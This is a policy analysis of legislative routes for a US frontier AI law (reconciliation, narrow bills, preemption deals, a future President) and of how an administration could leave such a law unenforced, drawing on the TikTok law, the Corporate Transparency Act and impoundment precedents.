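Senators can also use the Byrd rule to remove provisions that do not change spending or revenue, or change them only incidentally. Keeping such a provision takes 60 votes. In 2021 the Senate's parliamentarian advised that a $15 minimum wage broke the rule, although the Congressional Budget Office expected it to add $54 billion to deficits over ten years. A duty to report escaped agents would barely affect the budget, and any fines would be incidental to its purpose.

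The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, thinks a revived moratorium on state AI laws probably wouldn't qualify for reconciliation either. In 2025 the moratorium's sponsors tried to make it qualify by tying it to broadband funding. Democrats could use reconciliation to fund government testers, but not to require developers to give those testers access.

### Narrow bills passed one at a time

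A short bill gives opponents less to attack, and Trump would find it harder to explain a veto of one that only required companies to report break-ins. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, wants the new Congress to take up the AI Kill Switch Act and the AI Incident Reporting Act, which already have sponsors from both parties.

Keeping a bill short does not ensure that it passes, though. Warner told the Senate that his AI Safety Board bill was "as pared down as possible", yet it would have given a new regulator access to models at least 45 days before release and required incident reports within 30 days, or 72 hours for an imminent threat to national security. Cruz objected to the board's authority, Roll Call reported. A bill that writes CAISI into statute or creates a voluntary database of flaws has a better chance because it would not give anyone power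 over a model's release.

A contested bill can take about a week of Senate floor time if even one senator objects to quick passage, because the Senate may have to vote on cloture twice and allow up to 30 hours of debate after each vote. Leaders would probably find that time for only a few AI bills. Passing the law's provisions in separate bills also leaves it weaker until all of them have passed. For example, officials who could order corrections but didn't receive incident reports might not know when to use that power.

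The order in which Congress passes bills also affects bargaining. If it first passed the bills that industry wants, such as H.R. 9914 with its antitrust protection, it would have less to offer later in exchange for audits.

### Waiting for a new President

The next President takes office on 20 January 2029. A President who supports regulation could sign a strict law without asking for preemption in return, but Democrats would have to keep the House and, unless the Senate changed its rules, find 60 senators again. The election is two years away, and neither is certain.

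On the July FRONTIER Act's timetable, even a law signed as early as mid-2029 might not bring the first IVO reports until mid-2031. By then the law would apply to models at least four years newer than the ones that prompted it.

A better opportunity may come between the midterms and the start of the next primaries in early 2028. Anton Leicht, in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, advised people who want an AI law to prepare for it. Waiting is still better than accepting a weak federal law that preempts stricter state ones, because the three state laws would stay in force. Trump has a reason not to wait, since his successor might sign a stricter law that left the state laws in place.

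### What each route could carry

The ratings below are rough judgments based on the assumption that the President who takes office in 2029 favors regulation. A statute that does not mention state law generally sets a minimum that states can exceed.

| Route | Testing | Reporting | Corrective powers | Liability | Federal floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption deal | Likely, as outside audits | Likely; three states already require it | Possible, mainly for emergencies | Unlikely; Trump wants fewer lawsuits | Unlikely; it is what Democrats would trade |
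| Accord statute | Likely; companies have promised audits | Possible; the Accord only requires reports to the board | Unlikely; the Accord has none | Unlikely; companies would withdraw support | Possible, if the text omits state law |
| Defense bill | Possible, through the Energy Department | Possible, for hacks and security threats | Unlikely; one committee leader could block it | Unlikely; too far from defense | Possible, if the text omits state law |
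| Narrow bills | Possible, if voluntary | Likely; it has sponsors in both parties | Possible after a serious incident | Unlikely; industry would fight it hardest | Likely; a short bill can omit state law |
| New President in 2029 | Likely | Likely | Likely, if 60 senators agree | Possible; still needs Republicans | Likely |

Of the government's possible tools, reporting requirements have the best chance of passing before 2029, and corrective powers are the hardest to get. Democrats would therefore do well to pass reporting requirements early in a narrow bill and save preemption of state laws for a deal that includes corrective orders.

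### How a disaster could change the bargaining

In 2002 an accounting scandal produced a strict law within weeks. After the energy company Enron collapsed, the Republican House passed a fairly mild bill on corporate auditing. President George W. Bush preferred it to a tougher bill in the Democratic Senate, which a Senate committee approved on 18 June. A week later the telephone company WorldCom admitted that it had misstated its accounts by billions of dollars. The Senate passed its bill 97 to 0, and on 30 July Bush signed the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which created a board to oversee auditors and restricted their other business with clients.

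The Deepwater Horizon oil rig explosion in April 2010 killed 11 workers and caused an enormous spill, but Congress never enacted a comprehensive law on drilling safety. The House passed such a bill that July by 209 to 193, but the Senate did not vote on it. BP agreed to a $20 billion compensation fund, and the Obama administration reorganized the regulator and tightened the rules on its own. The first Trump administration loosened some of those rules in 2019.

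The response to the AI break-ins of 2026 has so far looked more like 2010, with an executive order and voluntary commitments instead of a statute. The outages that November added pressure, but the Director of National Intelligence said investigators had found no cyberattack. An incident would do more to change Republican votes if it had identifiable victims and investigators could trace it to one developer's model. Trump might then prefer signing a bill to defending a veto, and he would have less power to demand preemption in return.

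The president could also respond with another executive order. Even a deadly accident does not guarantee that Congress will act quickly. A collision near Washington killed 67 people in January 2025, and almost two years later Congress was still working on a response, a requirement in the 2027 defense bill that planes carry anti-collision technology.

In 2002, unusually, a finished bill was waiting when the second scandal broke. Schatz said in September that the Senate should return to Washington if an AI catastrophe happened before the election. If it had returned, the FRONTIER Act would still have been in committee, with drafting errors to correct.

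## Carrying out a law that the President vetoed

Even if Congress overrides a veto, the President still carries out the law. He appoints the officials who write the rules, proposes their budget and controls the Justice Department, which decides whether to sue companies that break the law. Trump's second administration has set aside most of one law that Congress enacted over his veto, and for a year it declined to enforce a separate law that the Supreme Court had just upheld.

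### The TikTok law

In 2024 Congress required TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to give up control of the app's American business by 19 January 2025. After that date, app stores and hosting companies that kept serving TikTok risked penalties of up to $5,000 per American user. The Supreme Court upheld the law two days before the deadline.

On the day the ban took effect, Apple and Google removed TikTok from their app stores, and Oracle and Akamai stopped hosting it. Rozenshtein's *The TikTok Ban Withers Away* (2025) says both hosts resumed service that evening, reportedly after Trump's team assured them they would face no liability. The next day, his first in office, Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days. Apple and Google restored the app in February. The law allowed only one 90-day extension, and only if a sale was under way, but Trump issued five orders delaying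 enforcement, according to the Center for American Progress' *The TikTok Deal Leaves Many Questions Unanswered*. Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026) reports that a sale closed on 22 January 2026, a year late.

The Justice Department also wrote to the companies, in some cases "irrevocably relinquishing any claims" against them for the periods covered by Trump's orders. It argued that Congress could not have meant the law to interfere with the President's powers over national security and foreign affairs. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok*, replied that the text is too clear to contain an exception for those powers, and that the department's promises probably do not bind a later administration.

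The companies' theoretical liability was $850 billion, or $5,000 for each of TikTok's 170 million American users. Brookings' *The TikTok ban that wasn't* reports that Akamai warned its investors it might still face liability. The companies served TikTok anyway, so even an enormous penalty has little effect if companies trust the President not to collect it. The penalty also gives him power over them, because he can resume enforcement against any company that displeases him. A President could use a frontier AI law the same way, by suing over breaches only when he disliked the developer.

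Courts seldom make the government enforce a law. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that judges generally cannot review an agency's decision not to act against someone. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), it held that states lacked standing (the legal right to bring a case) to demand more immigration arrests. In March 2026, two engineers who own shares in TikTok's competitors challenged the delays and the sale, and a former ByteDance employee later joined them. The government argues that they sued too late and lack standing. In July the appeals court left those questions to the judges who will hear the full case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Zhaocheng Tan v. Donald Trump*, which listed the case as ongoing in mid-November.

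A President may be less likely to leave an AI law unenforced than the TikTok precedent suggests. Enforcing the TikTok law would have taken a popular app away from its users, and the foreign affairs argument for not enforcing a law is weaker when the law mainly governs American companies. The threat of a ban may also have helped bring about the sale.

### A law enacted over Trump's veto

The defense bill that became law by override in January 2021 included the Corporate Transparency Act, which required companies to tell the Treasury Department who owns them. Trump vetoed the bill for other reasons. The White House had supported the House version of the act in 2019, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *Congress Passes the Corporate Transparency Act*.

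The Biden administration's rule covered about 32 million companies. Trump's Treasury exempted all domestic companies in March 2025 and made the exemption permanent in August 2026 (Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz, *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*). About 20,000 foreign companies still have to report, fewer than one in a thousand of those originally covered. The Government Accountability Office's *Corporate Transparency* (2026) recommended that Treasury address the resulting gap, but Treasury disagreed.

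Treasury did not have to defy the statute, because Congress had let it exempt any class of companies whose reports would not serve the public interest or be highly useful to law enforcement. A federal appeals court rejected a constitutional challenge to the law in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Corporate Transparency Act Block Lifted After Trump Rule Shakeup* (2025), and the Supreme Court later declined to hear two others, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear Corporate Transparency Act Challenges*.

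The FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary could do something similar by raising the compute threshold to, say, 10^30 operations. A court could strike down that rule only if someone with standing challenged it, and the exempted developers would have no reason to.

A state law that borrows definitions from a federal law can narrow when the federal law does. New York's law on company ownership uses the federal definition of a reporting company, so it now covers only foreign firms, according to Wyrick Robbins' *The Corporate Transparency Act*. A state that wants its AI law to serve as a backup to a federal one should write its own definitions.

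### Who would run the agency

Congress used to forbid the President to dismiss some regulators without cause. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court held by 6 to 3 that Congress could not protect members of the Federal Trade Commission in this way, and overruled a precedent from 1935. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court reasoned that an agency that writes binding rules, decides cases or sues companies exercises executive power. The Constitution gives that power to the President alone, so he must be able to remove the people who run the agency.

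The same day, the Court upheld job protection for the governors of the Federal Reserve because of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition". A new AI regulator would have no such tradition, so Trump could almost certainly dismiss its leaders at will, even if Congress set it up outside the Commerce Department.

The Court did not decide whether Congress can still protect "inferior officers", who work under a more senior appointee, from being fired. The FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary is probably an inferior officer, because the Secretary of Commerce would appoint and supervise them. But the Court's earlier exception covered inferior officers with limited duties and no policymaking role, and the Under Secretary would write the rules for the whole industry, so job protection for this post would probably fail too.

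Under the July text, the Secretary could appoint an opponent of the law without anyone's approval. Trahan's revision would instead give the work to an assistant secretary whom the Senate must confirm. A Democratic Senate could demand that a nominee commit to deadlines and reject one who refused.

Requiring Senate confirmation would not force Trump to nominate anybody, though. The Vacancies Act lets a President fill some posts temporarily when an official dies, resigns or cannot serve, but it might not apply to a post that nobody has ever held. Congress dealt with this problem in 2010 by letting the Treasury Secretary exercise some of the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's powers until the bureau had a director. An AI law could name a stand-in too, but that official would also answer to the President.

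If Congress chose a commission to carry out the law, it could require votes from both parties for any decision. That would make the rules hard for one President to weaken, but just as hard for the commission to issue.

### Withheld money

The July text appropriates no money. Its only fee covers the cost of registering large developers, so most of the work would depend on annual spending bills, which Trump could veto. He could also sign one and then refuse to spend the money.

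The Impoundment Control Act of 1974 lets a President ask Congress to cancel funds and hold them for 45 days of the session while it decides. Suppose Congress gave the AI office $100 million that expired on 30 September 2028, and on 20 August Trump asked Congress to cancel it. The money would expire before the 45 days ran out, so the office would lose it even if Congress ignored the request. Budget experts call this a pocket rescission. The White House budget office considers it legal, while GAO argues that it lets a President repeal spending without a new law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pocket Rescissions and the Impoundment Control Act*.

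Trump used the method on foreign aid in 2025. In August an appeals court panel ruled that only GAO can sue over funds withheld in violation of the 1974 act, according to Roll Call's *Court limits funding lawsuits to GAO* (2025). The panel later narrowed its opinion, but in September the Supreme Court let the administration withhold $4 billion. JURIST's *US Supreme Court lets Trump freeze $4 billion in foreign aid* (2025) reported that the justices thought the act probably bars suits by private groups, but that they did not finally decide the question.

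GAO has been reluctant to sue, although it has found more than half a dozen unlawful withholdings since January 2025, according to press reports collected by the budget newsletter fedbudgetguy. Susan Collins, the Republican who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, said in the fall of 2026 that GAO's acting head was "understandably" wary of suing without direct approval from Congress. The new Congress could give that approval and could also make the AI office's money available until spent. This would defeat a pocket rescission because the funds would never expire.

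### Where inaction would stop the FRONTIER Act

If no official acted, some duties in the July text before the U.S. House of Representatives would still bind developers, but others would never take effect.

| Provision | Who has to act first | Result if nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| Report on each new model | Nobody | Binds frontier developers from enactment |
| Framework and compliance audit | Nobody | Bind large developers after a year, but without the federal minimum |
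| 24-hour report of an imminent danger | Nobody | Developers must still tell a law enforcement agency |
| 72-hour incident report | Under Secretary sets up a reporting channel within 180 days | Developers can argue that they have nowhere to report |
| Assessment by an IVO | Under Secretary writes rules and grants a license | Never begins |
| Emergency order | Secretary of Commerce, who "may" issue one | No model stops |
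| Penalties | Attorney General sues | Developers pay nothing until a later administration sues |
| Enforcement by states | Under Secretary "may" write rules for opting in | States may be unable to take part |

The registration clause, by contrast, gives developers a small reason to want the office to open. After the first year, a large developer may not operate a frontier model without filing a statement in the form that the Under Secretary prescribes. If the office never produced a form, the developer could not comply and would face a penalty of $10,000 a day, though a court would probably excuse the company.

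The President could block enforcement by states, so it is not a reliable safeguard. State attorneys general can sue only if they opt in, and they can opt in only under federal rules that the Under Secretary need not write. Even if states could opt in, none could sue a developer while a federal suit over the same violation was pending, and a federal suit filed later would put the state's case on hold. The Justice Department could therefore file a weak case and let it drag on, or settle for a token sum and end the state's claim as well.

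Suppose Congress overrode a veto on 1 July 2027 and the administration then did nothing to carry out the law. Large developers would still owe frameworks by 1 July 2028. A developer that refused would face up to $200 million in penalties for about 200 days of violations by the time Trump left office on 20 January 2029. The government normally has five years to sue for civil penalties, so the next administration could still collect. Some developers would comply because of that risk, although the TikTok companies accepted a far larger one.

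### Designs that depend less on the President

Congress could write more of the law's provisions to work without agency rules. The law could, for instance, require developers to send their 72-hour reports to Congress and state attorneys general until the federal reporting channel opened. But a court may refuse to penalize a company under a provision too vague to give fair notice, so the statute itself would have to define terms such as "loss of control".

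For rules that an agency does have to write, Congress can set a default that takes effect if the agency misses its deadline. A 1984 law banned hazardous wastes from landfills after set dates unless the Environmental Protection Agency had issued treatment standards for them. This gave industry a reason to want the standards finished, and the agency issued the last of them on time in 1990. An AI law could set default minimum requirements for frameworks that are stricter than developers would like. It could safely adopt an existing published standard, but letting a private body change the legal requirements by revising that standard would invite a constitutional challenge. The default would also go out of date quickly.

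Courts can order an agency to issue an overdue rule. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court limited such orders to specific steps that a statute requires. The rules due within 180 days would qualify, but emergency orders would not, because the law says only that the Secretary "may" issue them. Judges can set a deadline but cannot dictate what the rule says, so the agency could still issue a weak one. An organization that lost business while waiting for a license to operate as an IVO would have a strong claim to standing to sue.

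These suits are slow. In 2010 Congress told the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to collect data on small-business loans. Advocates sued in 2019 and agreed on a timetable with the bureau in 2020, and the bureau issued the final rule in 2023. If the first AI rules were due in December 2027, a suit might do little more than get work on them started before the next administration took office.

State attorneys general can act much sooner, and Congress has let them enforce federal laws on health privacy and children's data. It could let them opt into the FRONTIER Act by sending a letter and allow their suits to continue unless the Justice Department won a judgment within a year. In his first TikTok order, Trump claimed that only the executive branch could enforce the TikTok law, according to Lawfare. An administration could make a similar constitutional argument against the states, and *Slaughter*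 would give it some support.

A private right of action would let individuals or companies sue over a breach of the statute, as distinct from suing for compensation after an accident. Standing is the main obstacle. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible terrorists or criminals. The Supreme Court allowed damages for the error only to the 1,853 whose reports the bureau had sent to other businesses. A person who only objected to a missing audit would have no concrete injury and would lose in federal court. Someone with a legal right to see a framework might do better, because the Court has sometimes treated the denial of required information as an injury. Congress could also allow suits in state courts, which set their own rules on standing.

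Funding the office outside the annual spending bills would protect its budget from a veto. The Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in 2024 for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which draws its money from the Federal Reserve. But it would not protect the office from a director who didn't want to spend the money. In February 2025 Russell Vought, the White House budget director and the bureau's acting director, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter.

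### Challenges by developers

A developer could argue that publishing a framework or a risk report is compelled speech, which the First Amendment restricts. Courts are lenient when a law requires businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their products, a standard from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). They are much stricter when a law makes a company express an opinion.

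Two appeals court rulings from 2024 help the developers. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the Ninth Circuit held that California probably could not make social media companies report how they define and handle hate speech and extremism. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, it ruled against requiring companies to assess and report how their online services might expose children to harmful content. That requirement closely resembles a framework, which also makes a company judge risks. xAI also raised a First Amendment claim in December 2025, when it sued over a California law on disclosing training data.

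The government could reply that both rulings concerned judgments about lawful speech, while a framework describes how a company tests whether a model can help with weapons or cyberattacks. That argument is good for test results and security procedures but weaker for broad statements about whether a model is safe. Congress could require facts instead of opinions. It could also provide that, if a court struck down the publication requirement, developers would still have to send the same documents to the government in confidence.

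The Justice Department might not defend the law in court. In 2011 the Obama administration stopped defending the Defense of Marriage Act, so House leaders hired lawyers to defend it. Democrats could do the same for an AI law. The Supreme Court has since doubted that one chamber of a legislature can always appeal on its own, so the statute should authorize both the House and the Senate to defend it.

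Developers could also challenge how the agency reads the statute. Until 2024, courts usually accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what a law means. The Sixth Circuit relied on that decision in January 2025 when it struck down the Federal Communications Commission's net neutrality rules. A court could also strike down a rule that defined "loss of control" broadly.

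*Loper Bright* also limits an agency that wants to weaken the law, because judges would not have to accept an unreasonably narrow definition. Congress can still give an agency discretion by saying so in the text. The July text does this for the compute threshold, where a hostile official could do the most damage. Congress might do better to clearly delegate technical testing methods and define itself which models and incidents the law covers.

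### What the safeguards would cost in votes

A safeguard has no value if including it keeps Congress from overriding the veto. Supporters need 11 Republican senators, so a clause that loses two of them has to win two others. The estimates below are rough because Congress has not voted on any of these designs for a frontier AI law.

| Safeguard | Likely cost in Republican votes | Reason |
|---|---|---|
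| Senate confirmation | Very low | Senators of both parties like to keep this power |
| Duties that need no rule | Low | The July text, with three Republican sponsors, already has several |
| Suits over missed deadlines | Low | General administrative law already allows them |
| Enforcement by states without federal permission | Moderate | Republicans sponsored a limited version, but industry wants one enforcer |
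| Strict default standards | Moderate to high | Developers would face them without a chance to comment |
| Funding outside annual appropriations | High | Republicans nearly halved the consumer bureau's funding limit in 2025 |
| Private right of action | High | Cruz opposed a 2024 privacy bill partly because it would have empowered trial lawyers |

Enforcement by states probably offers the most protection relative to what it requires. It doesn't need federal money or an Under Secretary willing to enforce the law, and Republican attorneys general might help win votes for it. In 2025, 40 state attorneys general from both parties signed a letter against the moratorium on state AI laws.
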